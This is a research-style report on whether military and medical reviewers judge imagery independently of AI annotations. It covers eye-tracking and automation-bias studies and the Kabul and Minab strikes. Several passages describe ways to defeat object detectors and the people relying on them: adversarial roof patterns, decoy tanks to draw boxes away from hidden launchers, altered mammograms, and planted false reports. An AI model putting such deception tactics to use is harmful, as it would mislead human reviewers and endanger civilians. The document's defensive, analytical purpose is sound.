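A box around an object may also make a reviewer stop searching sooner. People rarely search a picture exhaustively, and they stop when they decide they have looked enough. After confirming three trucks, a reviewer can feel finished with the frame and move on without examining the far end of the road.

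A reviewer may look straight at a truck but demand stronger evidence before she reports it, because the detector didn't mark it. She may take a dim shape for a shed when she would have called it a truck on a frame without annotations. She is treating the missing box as evidence that the shape isn't a truck, which is reasonable if the detector seldom misses anything.

A reviewer can miss an unmarked truck for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Fainter boxes might help if the boxes draw attention away from the truck, but would do little if the reviewer sees it and dismisses it.

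An experimenter cannot distinguish these mechanisms by counting misses alone, but counting false alarms as well helps a little. Suppose that without boxes a reviewer reports 70% of the trucks in question and raises a false alarm on 5% of the frames that have no such truck. Her sensitivity (d′) is then 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.17. With boxes, she reports 40% of the trucks. If she has merely become stricter about what she reports, her d′ is unchanged and her false alarm rate should fall to about 0.8%. If she is examining four-sevenths of each frame as carefully as before, it should fall to about 2.9%. The experimenter would need many hundreds of frames to tell those rates apart.

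Eye tracking can answer this more directly. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026), a doctoral thesis on breast screening, sorts missed cancers by where and for how long the radiologist looked. In a search error, the radiologist's eyes never came near the cancer. In a recognition error, they rested on it for a second or less, and in a decision error they rested on it for longer but the radiologist still did not act. Capture should delay a reviewer's first look at an unmarked object. Early stopping should produce more search errors and shorter viewing times on images with nothing to find, and a stricter standard should produce more decision errors. The one-second limit is only a convention, though, and a long look doesn't prove that someone recognised an object and then rejected it.

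### Rare targets and soldiers' headsets

The first military experiments used head-worn displays, which draw symbols over the wearer's view of the world. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), eight civilians and eight army personnel wore glasses that simulated such a display in a room whose walls showed hilly terrain. They searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines, each of which appeared in 30% of trials. For half of these targets, an arrow pointed the way and turned into a frame around the target once it came into view.

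In the remaining 10% of trials, the terrain contained both one of those ordinary targets and a nuclear device. The device never had a cue. The instructions made reporting it the highest priority, and the experimenters gave it more contrast with the background than the other targets had, so it should have been the easiest to see.

The cues helped people find the ordinary targets but drew their attention away from the device. People were also more likely to detect common targets, which they expected, than rare ones, whatever the targets' priority.

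Participants could report only one detection per trial. If the arrow led them quickly to a tank, they could report it and stop searching, so the experiment can't distinguish between the arrow holding their attention and their ending the search early. It may also overstate how much an arrow would hinder a reviewer who has to count every vehicle in a frame.

The loss was smaller when the symbols stayed fixed to the terrain as the wearer's head moved than when they stayed in one place on the display. Boxes drawn around trucks in a video are more like the terrain-fixed symbols, because they move with the trucks. In a further experiment, the loss shrank again when people used a handheld display. But a handheld screen keeps the marks off the scene, whereas a reviewer's annotations lie on the image she is searching.

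Later studies by Yeh and others found a similar trade-off. *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, by Warden, Wickens and colleagues, reports that cues in a headset consistently beat similar cues on a display that the user had to look down at, with the smaller drawback that users missed more small targets that had no cue. Warden and colleagues attribute those extra misses to clutter, meaning that the symbols got in the way of the scene behind them. Clutter is a fourth possible cause of misses. It would matter in a crowded vehicle park, but on the farm road a thin box around the third truck doesn't cover anything forty metres away.

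A good cue can help people find an object faster and with fewer errors. In one experiment, 25 people wearing headsets looked for one object among 32 built from toy bricks and spread around half a room. Without a cue, they took 10.2 seconds on average and made errors on 18.8% of trials. With an arrow that always pointed at the right object, they took 4.9 seconds and made errors on 7.3%.

A simple model of search accounts for the time saved. If a person inspects objects one by one and stops at the target, she inspects about half of them on average, so the search takes

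a + nT/2,

where n is the number of objects, T is the time to inspect one and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. From these results, Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, put a at 4.6 seconds and T at 0.33. For 32 objects, that gives 9.9 seconds without a cue. With a perfect cue, the person inspects one object, and the time falls to a + T, or 4.9 seconds. All of the saving comes from not looking at the other objects. To be sure that there was no second target, she would have to inspect all 32, which would take about 15 seconds with or without the arrow.

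The same paper reports an experiment with imperfect cues. Fifty-six people studied a picture of a target for five seconds, then searched for it among 48 objects. For half of the participants, the cue was always right. For the other half, who had been warned that the cues might be unreliable, it was wrong on 17% of trials. On those trials, the cue indicated a similar object, the target was not in the room, and the correct answer was to report it absent.

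People were correct on 65% of trials without a cue, 89% when the arrow was correct, and 13% when it was wrong. Another cue kept a picture of the target in view but did not show where the target was. Accuracy with that cue fell less, from 80% when the cue was correct to 43% when it was wrong, probably because people could compare the object with the picture instead of relying on memory. Each person saw only two wrong cues of each kind, but the difference between the arrow and the picture was large.

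This experiment measured whether people accept a wrong object when a cue points to it. It had no unmarked target for them to overlook, so its results apply more to a box around a decoy than to the fourth truck. Warden and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which soldiers used a cue that was right 85% of the time. Showing the cue as an arrow in a headset, rather than on a handheld display, helped them more when the cue was right and misled them more when it pointed at something that wasn't a target.

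In *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) ran three experiments, on a wide desktop screen, in a headset and in virtual reality. Participants searched for a routine target, which was sometimes cued, and a less expected but more important one, which never was. Cues made the search more efficient, and people again followed incorrect cues. Cues also seemed to make people miss the important target more often, but this was only a trend. The effect that Yeh and colleagues found is therefore too small or too unstable to appear clearly every time.

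One possible reason is inattentional blindness, which is the failure to notice something in plain view because of attending to something else. In *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, Nicoll (2024) studied this at Flinders University in Australia using a video game. Participants watched over an area as soldiers would and clicked on any threats. Cues marked the common threats but never a rare one.

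In the first experiment, everyone played both with and without cues, and the rare threat appeared repeatedly. The cues were always accurate and helped with the common threats. People missed more of the rare threats with cues, but this was only a trend. In the second experiment, each person played under one condition, and the rare threat appeared once. People missed it more often with cues, whether or not the cues were informative. A third experiment repeated this design in virtual reality. Informative cues had a similar effect, while the results for uninformative cues were closer to those for no cues.

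Participants in the first experiment had probably learned to expect the rare threat after seeing it a few times. If so, a reviewer who found a patterned roof last week may be fairly safe from this kind of blindness. The first successful use of a new pattern would then be the hardest to catch, because reviewers would not have seen it before.

### When searchers stop early

The best experiment on early stopping had people search for letters rather than soldiers. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) analysed data from 163 people, most of whom took part online. Each picture showed 12 faint, rotated letters behind visual noise that resembled breast tissue. A third of the pictures contained one T, and all the other letters were Ls. Participants had to say whether there was a T.

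One group saw no cues, while the other two sometimes saw a red circle around a letter. When a picture contained the target, a T, the circle was around it 75% of the time for one cued group and 25% for the other. The rest of the time it was around an L. Half of the pictures without a T also had a circle. Both cued groups received the same instructions, which said only that the circle would sometimes mark the target.

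| | No circles | Circle right 25% of the time | Circle right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the T, all pictures | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Found the T when the circle was on it | – | 84% | 89% |
| Found the T when the circle was on an L | – | 62% | 42% |
| Time to answer "no T" correctly, with a circle on an L | – | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |

When people searched for a T among other letters, the reliable circle helped overall, but when it was on the wrong letter, they missed 58% of the Ts instead of 37%. The unreliable circle caused no such increase in misses, even though people used it, finding a T inside it faster than the group without circles did.

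The shorter times on pictures without a T suggest that people stopped searching early. People with the reliable circle took 3.3 seconds when it appeared and 3.5 seconds when it didn't, so they had become quicker in general and stopped slightly sooner when they saw a circle. There was less evidence that the circle captured attention. When people found a T outside the circle, they took about as long as people without circles. Moher and colleagues had expected a delay, and suggest that the circle may have hidden it by prompting people to start searching sooner. There was also no clear evidence that the circle made people stricter about reporting a T. False alarms in the reliable group fell from 6% without a circle to 4% with one, but this could be chance.

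Stopping early was partly a sensible response to the odds. The experiment was designed so that when the reliable circle was on an L, there was a T somewhere else only 20% of the time, compared with 43% for the unreliable circle. But strategy may not be the whole explanation. In earlier work by Moher, a conspicuous object that was never the target also made people stop sooner. In another study that the paper cites, telling people to ignore the cues reduced the errors from wrong cues but did not eliminate them.

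A third of these pictures contained a target, participants could take up to 20 seconds, and nothing depended on their answers, so the percentages shouldn't be used to predict how a reviewer of drone video would perform. The comparison between the two circles is more useful, because both groups saw the same pictures and only the circles differed. It suggests that a detector with a good record does more to discourage people from searching the rest of the frame.

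### What radiologists look at

Radiologists, like imagery analysts, search images for a living, and many already use software that marks suspicious areas. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, published by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues in July 2025, reports an eye-tracking study of 12 Dutch radiologists. Each read mammograms from 150 women, 75 of whom had breast cancer, first without AI and then, at least seven weeks later, with it. The AI showed an overall risk category immediately, and the radiologist could click a button to see marks on the suspicious areas.

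| | Without AI | With AI | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (area under the curve) | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Cancers found | 81.7% | 87.2% | No (p = 0.06) |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% | No |
| Share of breast area looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Time looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | Yes |
| Reading time per case | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | No |

The area under the curve is the chance that a radiologist gives a randomly chosen cancer case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It rose for the group as a whole even though the radiologists looked at about a seventh less of the breast. They spent about the same time on each case but more of that time on the cancer.

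According to Gommers's thesis, radiologists looked at 7.5% of the breast before they switched on the marks and 4.7% afterward. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the marks, since people tend to look at less of an image the second time through. The comparison between sessions has a similar weakness, because the session with AI always came second, when the radiologists had already seen the images. Two of the 12 radiologists looked at more of the breast with AI.

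The radiologists missed 165 cancers in 900 readings without AI and 115 with it. Search errors fell from about 21 to 10, recognition errors from 50 to 24 and decision errors from 94 to 81 (calculated from the published percentages). Even without AI, the radiologists had looked for more than a second at most of the cancers they missed, so showing someone the whole image doesn't guarantee that she will report what is in it. Decision errors rose from 57% to 71% of all misses, as a stricter standard would predict, but the change was not statistically significant.

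The study provides little evidence about cancers that the AI overlooked, because the AI put no cancer in its low-risk category. The cases most like the fourth truck were four cancers to which the AI gave an intermediate rating. Radiologists found those in 22 of 48 readings without AI and 19 of 48 with it. One was a mass in a 50-year-old woman's left breast. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled her for further tests without the AI, and four did with it. Four cancers are too few to establish an effect.

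Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes an editorial in which Jeremy Wolfe, a visual search researcher at Harvard Medical School, raises a different concern. Half of the women in the study had cancer, compared with about 0.4% of women in North American screening. Even if AI safely removed half of the screening cases, the share with cancer among the rest would rise only to 0.8%. People are more likely to miss targets when they are rare, or as Wolfe and Karla Evans put it, "If you don't find it often, you often don't find it". Wolfe therefore wants the AI tested on an ordinary screening population. His concern applies at least as much to military imagery, where a reviewer might work for months without seeing a deliberately hidden vehicle and would have little reason from experience to think that searching outside the boxes was worth the time.

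Two later studies deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed the cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

The ten readers missed 29% of the cancers when they read alone and 61% when the AI had failed to mark them. These rates are almost the same as the 30% and 60% in the worked example, but only by coincidence. A study of ten people reading 14 difficult mammograms can't establish a miss rate for drone imagery, but it does show that a doubling of the miss rate is realistic for experienced professionals.

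The mechanism is less clear. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort. A 6% change seems small beside a fall of 32 percentage points in cancers found, so readers may also have treated the absence of an AI mark as evidence against cancer. Readers became less likely to recall healthy women too. Where the AI had wrongly marked something, the median share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. A stricter standard for recall would explain both changes, but so would greater caution about recalls in the second session, whatever the AI showed.

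In the other study, from Gommers's thesis, nine radiologists read 150 cases with and without AI in random order, which avoids that weakness. On the 102 cases the AI had assessed well, their area under the curve rose from 0.90 to 0.97 with AI. On the 48 it had assessed badly, it fell from 0.38 to between 0.21 and 0.23, whether the marks appeared at once or only on request. A value below 0.5 means the radiologists tended to find the healthy cases more suspicious than the cancers, even without AI. So images that mislead software can also mislead people, although this may not hold for adversarial patterns.

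The readers in Taib and colleagues' study were worse off even though the AI was wrong about 28 of the 60 cases, while Moher's participants coped well with a circle that was usually wrong. Moher's participants had 50 practice trials with feedback and then 300 more to learn how far to trust the circle. The readers had 60 cases and little previous experience with this kind of AI. A reviewer whose detector suddenly became unreliable would be more like those readers.

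### When an opponent chooses what the detector marks

Looking less at unmarked areas is efficient if they rarely contain anything. Gommers points out that experienced radiologists also look at less of an image than beginners and do better, because they know where to look. With annotations, the software partly determines where reviewers look. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers judges the risk from wrong AI information to be relatively low, since AI can read mammograms about as well as radiologists do. But an opponent, unlike a tumour, can adapt to the software.

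The results from Moher and colleagues can replace the invented numbers in the earlier worked example. People who trusted the circle missed 58% of the Ts outside it and 11% of those inside it. If the circle is wrong for a share q of the Ts, their overall miss rate is

0.58q + 0.11(1 − q) = 0.11 + 0.47q.

At the experiment's q of 0.25, the formula gives a miss rate of about 23%, well below the 37% for people without circles. Above a q of about 0.55, people would miss more with the circle than without it. If the reliable circle had suddenly started being wrong 75% of the time and people had gone on trusting it, the formula gives a miss rate of 46%. The group whose circle actually was wrong that often missed only 33%, because its members had learned to search the rest of the picture.

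So the harm comes more from a good detector that fails without warning than from a poor one, and an attack aims to cause that kind of failure. Improving the detector lowers the miss rate on most days, but it may also make reviewers search less carefully on the day of an attack. A reviewer who learned of an attack could widen her search, as the group with the unreliable circle did. An early warning might therefore help more than removing the boxes permanently.

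An opponent could also try to add marks by parking an inflatable tank at one end of a field, where the detector will put a box on it, and hiding a launcher at the other end. The box would then draw the reviewer's attention away from the launcher, as a usually reliable circle does when it marks the wrong letter, even if the reviewer eventually recognised the tank as a fake. The opponent would not need to know how the detector works, only to be confident that it will mark something that looks like a tank. This prediction extrapolates from letters to vehicles, but the tactic would be cheap to try.

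None of these studies tested deliberate manipulation, in which someone designs an error to hide a particular object from a particular detector. The researchers either chose which cues would be wrong or used mistakes the software had made by itself. The participants were students, online volunteers, army personnel and radiologists, not trained imagery analysts. Analysts may have habits that protect them, such as working across a frame in strips, although years of training did not protect the readers in Taib and colleagues' study. A printed pattern might also catch the eye in a way that a faint tumour or a grey letter does not, in which case the truck without a box could be the most conspicuous one on the road.

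## Whether reviewers judge for themselves once they have the imagery

A reviewer who can see the imagery as well as the label can overrule a detector that has labelled a tank "truck", provided the label doesn't sway her. Removing the label may not make her judgement independent, since people who look at plain imagery usually already have some idea of what it shows.

### Cadets and wrong labels

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest military experiment, which tested officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each cadet played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon, covering colleagues from 500 metres away during a reconnaissance mission. The briefing described the area as hostile but warned that civilians there also carried weapons. The cadets could fire, by clicking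 a mouse, only if they positively identified hostile intent.

Each cadet watched 12 of 24 clips, each about 20 seconds long. In one series, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin and produced a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past and produced a gun or a phone. The researchers counted shooting as correct if the person had a rifle or gun, and holding fire as correct otherwise. Eight of the 24 clips had a correct text label, eight had a wrong one and eight had none. The labels imitated those of a commercial detector.

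In the first round, with 54 cadets, the labels made no difference. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred it and tested 27 other cadets. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no statistically significant effect.

| Correct decisions | Clear footage, 54 cadets | Dark, blurred footage, 27 cadets |
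|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong label | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| All clips | 77.6% | 69.4% |

(The paper presents the label figures as results for the first series only. But they average out at the totals for both series, and its results for the first series alone are much lower, so they almost certainly cover all the clips.)

In the blurred round the cadets did best with wrong labels, presumably by chance. But the share who said a wrong label had hurt their decision rose from 34.2% with clear footage to 45.2% with blurred footage, and the share who said a correct label had helped rose from 29.1% to 37.7%. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that people rely on labels more when the footage is unclear. The cadets' decisions don't show this, and the cadets may not have been good judges of what had influenced them. Most were confident they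 had decided correctly even when they had not.

### How much the null result rules out

The first, clear round produced about 216 decisions for each kind of label, and the second, blurred round about 108. If we treat each decision as independent, which is only roughly right, the 95% range for the harm done by a wrong label, compared with a correct one, is −5 to +11 percentage points in the clear round and −15 to +9 in the blurred round. So wrong labels could have spoiled nearly one decision in ten in either round without the experiment detecting it, but it would very likely have detected an effect of 30 or 40 points.

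The cadets also had little reason to trust the labels. Half the labels were wrong, the cadets had been told in the briefing that labels could be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the system after its first mistake. The people in Moher's letter search likewise learned to look beyond a circle that was usually wrong. A detector that an army chose to deploy would be right far more often, so reviewers would trust it more. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future experiments use labels that are right 80% of the time.

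The task was also simple, because one person approached in plain view and the cadets didn't have to search for anything. Some found the clips slow, so they had plenty of time to study the object. The result is a reasonable guide to what happens when a detector labels an easily recognisable tank "truck", but a poor one when a reviewer has a few seconds to classify a small, half-hidden vehicle. It has no bearing on objects the detector leaves unmarked.

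The fall in accuracy between the rounds also may not be due to the blur alone, because different cadets saw the blurred footage. Twelve of the 27 cadets in the second round were in their second year, while everyone in the first round was in their third or fourth.

### Radiologists who followed wrong advice

Effects of 30 percentage points or more occur in radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, each with a suggested grade that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

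In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?*, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) also tested whether it matters if the software shows where it found something. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI and then with sham AI results that wrongly cleared four X-rays and wrongly flagged eight. In one session, a box outlined the suspicious area.

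| | Misses on X-rays the AI wrongly cleared | False alarms on X-rays the AI wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI verdict without a box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI verdict with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Both kinds of wrong advice led to more errors, with or without a box. The radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes, perhaps because a box shows the reader where to check and so makes the software's mistakes easier to see. But the difference is only about three of 24 readings, from six radiologists reading four X-rays each. In the remaining session, without boxes, the radiologists believed that nobody would keep a record of the AI's verdict, and their false alarms fell from 86.0% to 80.5%. A reviewer may therefore find it harder to overrule a detector if she expects to explain her decision later.

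Newer studies consistently find that wrong advice can change what experts report, but they differ on how. The British screening readers in Taib and colleagues' study became better at clearing healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, the reverse of what Bernstein and colleagues found. Findings also conflict well beyond radiology. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared 37 studies of people using AI to interpret data and make decisions. Some found that people deferred to the AI against their own judgement, while others found little or no sign of this, even where the software played much the same role. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute the conflict mostly to vaguely described tasks and too little testing with the systems' intended users.

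The cadets and the radiologists differed in at least two ways that could explain their results. The radiologists had more reason to trust the advice, since it was right in 70% to 87% of cases, while the cadets' labels were right only half the time. The radiologists' judgements were also harder. A gun in clear footage is usually recognisable, whereas competent radiologists often disagree about how suspicious a shadow is. If this difference in difficulty matters, a wrong label will do most harm when two objects already look alike, as when a distant T-72 tank is labelled a T-90. An opponent trying to make a detector misclassify something would then do best to choose a wrong class that a person could believe.

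### The man with the camera

The Australian experiment also shows how people judge without a label. The camera, which had an unusual shape, influenced the cadets by far the most. The researchers had chosen it because soldiers and software both meet unfamiliar objects in war. The paper's statistical model estimates that when a man in uniform produced a rifle and the label was wrong, 93.7% of decisions were correct in clear footage. When he produced the camera, 32.1% were correct, so about two thirds of the cadets would have shot him. In the blurred footage, about four fifths would have shot him.

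The paper's discussion seems to contradict this. It describes the cadets as hesitant to fire, reporting that they were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire but only 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. Half of the clips showed a weapon, so those two figures should average about 77.6%, the overall score for clear footage, but they average 82.5%.

The caption of the chart offers a better reading, since it says the results are divided by what the cadet decided. In that case, 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire were right, and 68.9% of the shots were. If s is the share of clips in which cadets fired, then

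0.689s + 0.961(1 − s) = 0.776,

which gives s = 0.68. The cadets fired in about 68% of the clips, although only about half showed a weapon. They shot well over nine in ten of the armed people and about four in ten of the unarmed ones. In the blurred round, they shot about half of the unarmed people. This matches the model's figures for the camera. The cadets were too quick to shoot, and an army that trained them to hesitate less would be correcting the wrong fault.

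Most of this would have happened without labels. The published coefficients imply that, with no label, cadets would have shot about six in ten men in uniform who produced the camera in clear footage, and about nine in ten in blurred footage. These estimates are rough, particularly the second, and they assume that labels affected the camera and rifle clips equally. Still, the cadets had an unmarked view of the object and often got it wrong. When a man came out of a cabin holding something unfamiliar, their briefing that they were protecting colleagues in hostile territory probably influenced what they thought it was.

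### Eight hours of video in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The target was a white Toyota Corolla driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation. After a deadly attack on the city's airport three days earlier, intelligence reports had warned that the Afghan branch of Islamic State would use a white Corolla and a motorcycle in another attack. A drone spotted Ahmadi's Corolla near a building that analysts associated with the group, and several drones followed him for about eight hours.

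The analysts interpreted what they saw to fit the warning. Ahmadi made several stops, and they judged his route to be evasive. He and other men carefully loaded heavy containers of water, which the analysts took for explosives. A motorcycle appeared nearby. When he parked in a courtyard and someone shut the gate, the analysts concluded that the attackers were making final preparations.

The US military initially called the strike righteous. After a *New York Times* investigation challenged that account, an Air Force inquiry found that the car had posed no danger. Shiri Krebs, a law professor at Deakin University, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Drone Looking Glass* that the inquiry blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to interpret new evidence to fit it.

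A small calculation shows how a long recording can make this worse. Suppose the analysts thought at first that there was a 10% chance the car held a bomb, and then saw five things that each seemed twice as likely if it did (the numbers are invented). Each doubles the odds, so the odds rise from 1 to 9 to

(1/9) × 2⁵ = 32/9,

or a probability of about 78%. But aid workers also make stops, carry containers and close gates. If each of those things was just as likely on an ordinary working day, the chance should have stayed at 10%. More hours of video would have supplied more such observations, and more confidence, without making the belief any better founded.

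Trees and an overhang also hid part of the courtyard from the video, and one analyst noticed movement from the house only when it was too late to react. After commanders approved the strike, a report came in that the attackers had postponed their plan until the next day, but it had no effect because the team did not want to lose sight of the car. McGuirl, Sarter and Woods saw something similar in a simulation of decisions under pressure. People with a continuous aerial picture trusted it more than written and spoken reports, and nearly all of them missed important changes that appeared only in those reports.

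This doesn't show that the analysts would have done better without the video, and Krebs explicitly rejects that conclusion. She argues that the video's benefits hide its blind spots. In her other main example, from Gaza in January 2009, Israeli forces shelled a family's house and killed 21 civilians after someone viewing a drone image of five men carrying firewood mistook the wood for rocket-propelled grenades. Because the image was grainy and the fighting was intense, the viewer had to infer more of what it showed, and recent experience suggested how to interpret it.

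Both cases became public because they ended in disaster. Armed forces rarely publish cases in which a careful look at the video stopped a strike, so these two can show how a misreading happens but not how often.

### An old file entry at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, a missile strike hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Kaine (2026), a US senator who wrote to the defence secretary in July about the strike, said it killed over 150 civilians, most of them children. Hürriyet Daily News reported more than 165 deaths.

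There is wide agreement that the central mistake was in data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service. The data was years out of date and still listed the building as part of a military base. The change was visible in commercial satellite images from 2018, which show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to a September report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it, but in a system not connected to the main military database. According to Kaine, officials went on revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

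Accounts of the software's role in this have changed. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed the intelligence staff who compile target lists before a war, not AI. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) that month also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. In September, Bloomberg published findings from an unreleased Pentagon review. The review listed overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts, according to the summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

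凤凰网 reports that some staff at US Central Command, which directed the campaign, had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent target information. Palantir, which makes the system, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. The two sets of accounts are compatible, because the false entry could have been a human error that people wrongly expected software to catch. How much that expectation mattered, compared with other failures, remains in dispute. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). As of late September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

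Albergotti's account of the usual procedure suggests how a reviewer could have had the imagery and still approved the target. People normally look over each target in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems wrong, they can have software compare the latest image with earlier ones, pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. The comparison might well have shown the new walls and the separate entrance, but under this procedure it happens only after someone becomes suspicious. A reviewer had little reason to be suspicious of the file, because a walled compound with several buildings is roughly what she would expect a base to look like.

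If software compared every target with its older images, the check would not depend on her suspecting something. That is a reason to show reviewers annotations, at least ones that mark what has changed since someone last confirmed the target.

### Expectations that act like labels

The two strikes suggest that an intelligence warning or an old database entry can, much like an annotation, shape what a reviewer expects to see before she looks at the imagery. Removing the boxes from the screen doesn't remove that expectation, because it comes from information she got elsewhere. Neither strike is a known case of adversarial manipulation. Nobody is reported to have disguised the Corolla as a bomber's car or the school as a barracks, and the published findings on Kabul attribute the error to the way people read the video, not to a detector's label.

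This weakens the claim that a reviewer with unmarked imagery is an independent check. If two reviewers have read the same false file entry and that entry causes all their errors, they will misread the same frames, and the second reviewer adds nothing. The many people who watched Ahmadi's car in Kabul were in roughly this position.

A detector might be more independent in this respect, since it usually classifies what is in the picture without using the file. If a detector had marked a football pitch inside a supposed military compound, the label would at least have contradicted the entry. A detector would not have helped in Kabul, because the correct label would have been "car".

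An opponent could exploit expectations too, although neither case involved this. To hide a launcher on the farm road, he could print a pattern for its roof, or he could feed the reviewer's headquarters a false report that a convoy of civilian fuel trucks was due. The false report might work on people whether or not they saw any boxes, and it would leave no trace in the image. A look-first order would protect the reviewer from it only if her superiors also held back the report until she had recorded her judgement.

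A reviewer often needs to know what she is looking for, so earlier intelligence can't always be withheld from her. Krebs instead proposes that teams make disagreements about drone video more visible to decision-makers, and that a separate group develop alternative interpretations of the same footage. In Kabul, such a group might have asked what else a man could be carrying in heavy containers. Krebs gives no trial results for either proposal, and a group that had read the same warning about a white Corolla might have started from the same belief as the reviewers.

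## Whether people can see manipulation in unmarked imagery

The people watching the video from Kabul misread it even though it was genuine. If an opponent has manipulated the imagery, a reviewer also has to notice that something is wrong with the picture or the software. Removing the annotation boxes from her screen can help her notice only if the manipulation is visible to a person.

Researchers usually test whether people can spot manipulated pictures by mixing them with genuine ones and asking which are which. These experiments did not compare screens with and without annotations, and few used images taken from above, but they give a rough idea of how much manipulation people can detect from the picture alone.

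### Patterns and faint changes

How often people notice an adversarial pattern depends on the pattern. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, showed 28 people pairs of pictures, one clean and one containing an adversarial patch. Participants picked out one kind of patch 94.5% of the time and another kind 4.2% of the time. They all had a background in machine learning and a clean picture for comparison, so a reviewer would probably notice the fainter kind even less often. However, these were digital images, and a pattern on a real roof usually has to be bolder.

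A reviewer may not need to notice a faint change that affects the software, because the truck still looks like a truck and she can still count it. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) make the same point about medical images in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They think an expert may easily catch such an attack because the software's answer doesn't match what is plainly in the picture.

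To catch the attack itself, she has to know the software's output. If she sees only the unmarked frame, she may correctly count four trucks without learning that the detector counted three. A person or a simple program has to compare the two counts to find out that the detector has a problem with that roof.

Software can also search for the patterns themselves. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, added ten existing patterns to satellite images and trained a program to find them. It scored 0.999 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Van Etten then made 24 new patterns for disguising vehicles in drone images and trained another program on ten of them. That program scored 0.68 on average at finding patterns, while the vehicle detector scored 0.55 at finding vehicles without a pattern. Most of these patterns would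 therefore have made a vehicle easier to find for anyone who ran both programs.

The program scored below 0.15 on two of the patterns, probably because they differed from the ones it had learned from. Software built to find or remove patches also failed in most attempts on the fainter patches in Dutta and Zhang's study. Pattern-finding software therefore seems best at catching patterns that someone has already collected. Van Etten's study had no human observers, so it isn't known whether people would have noticed the two patterns the program mostly missed.

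If such a program found the pattern on the fourth roof, the natural way to tell the reviewer would be to draw a box around it. The box would lead her to the truck that the vehicle detector had missed. This annotation would help her more than an unmarked frame, at least when the pattern is already known.

### Altered content

If someone has erased a truck from an image, the reviewer has to notice the alteration, because the truck is no longer there to find. The most detailed evidence on whether experts can notice such changes comes from a study of mammograms by Zhou and colleagues, who added signs of cancer to images of healthy women and removed them from images of women with cancer.

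The alterations fooled a diagnostic model on 251 (69.1%) of the 363 images it had classified correctly before they were altered. It was fooled by 42 of the 44 images with cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with cancer inserted.

Five breast imaging specialists then judged 436 images, half of them altered, and could answer "real", "not real" or "unsure". They spotted between 29% and 71% of the altered images. Next, they studied 100 altered images beside the originals, with a third image showing the difference, and then judged 440 new images.

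| Reader (years of experience) | Altered images spotted, before training | Real images recognised, before | Altered images spotted, after | Real images recognised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
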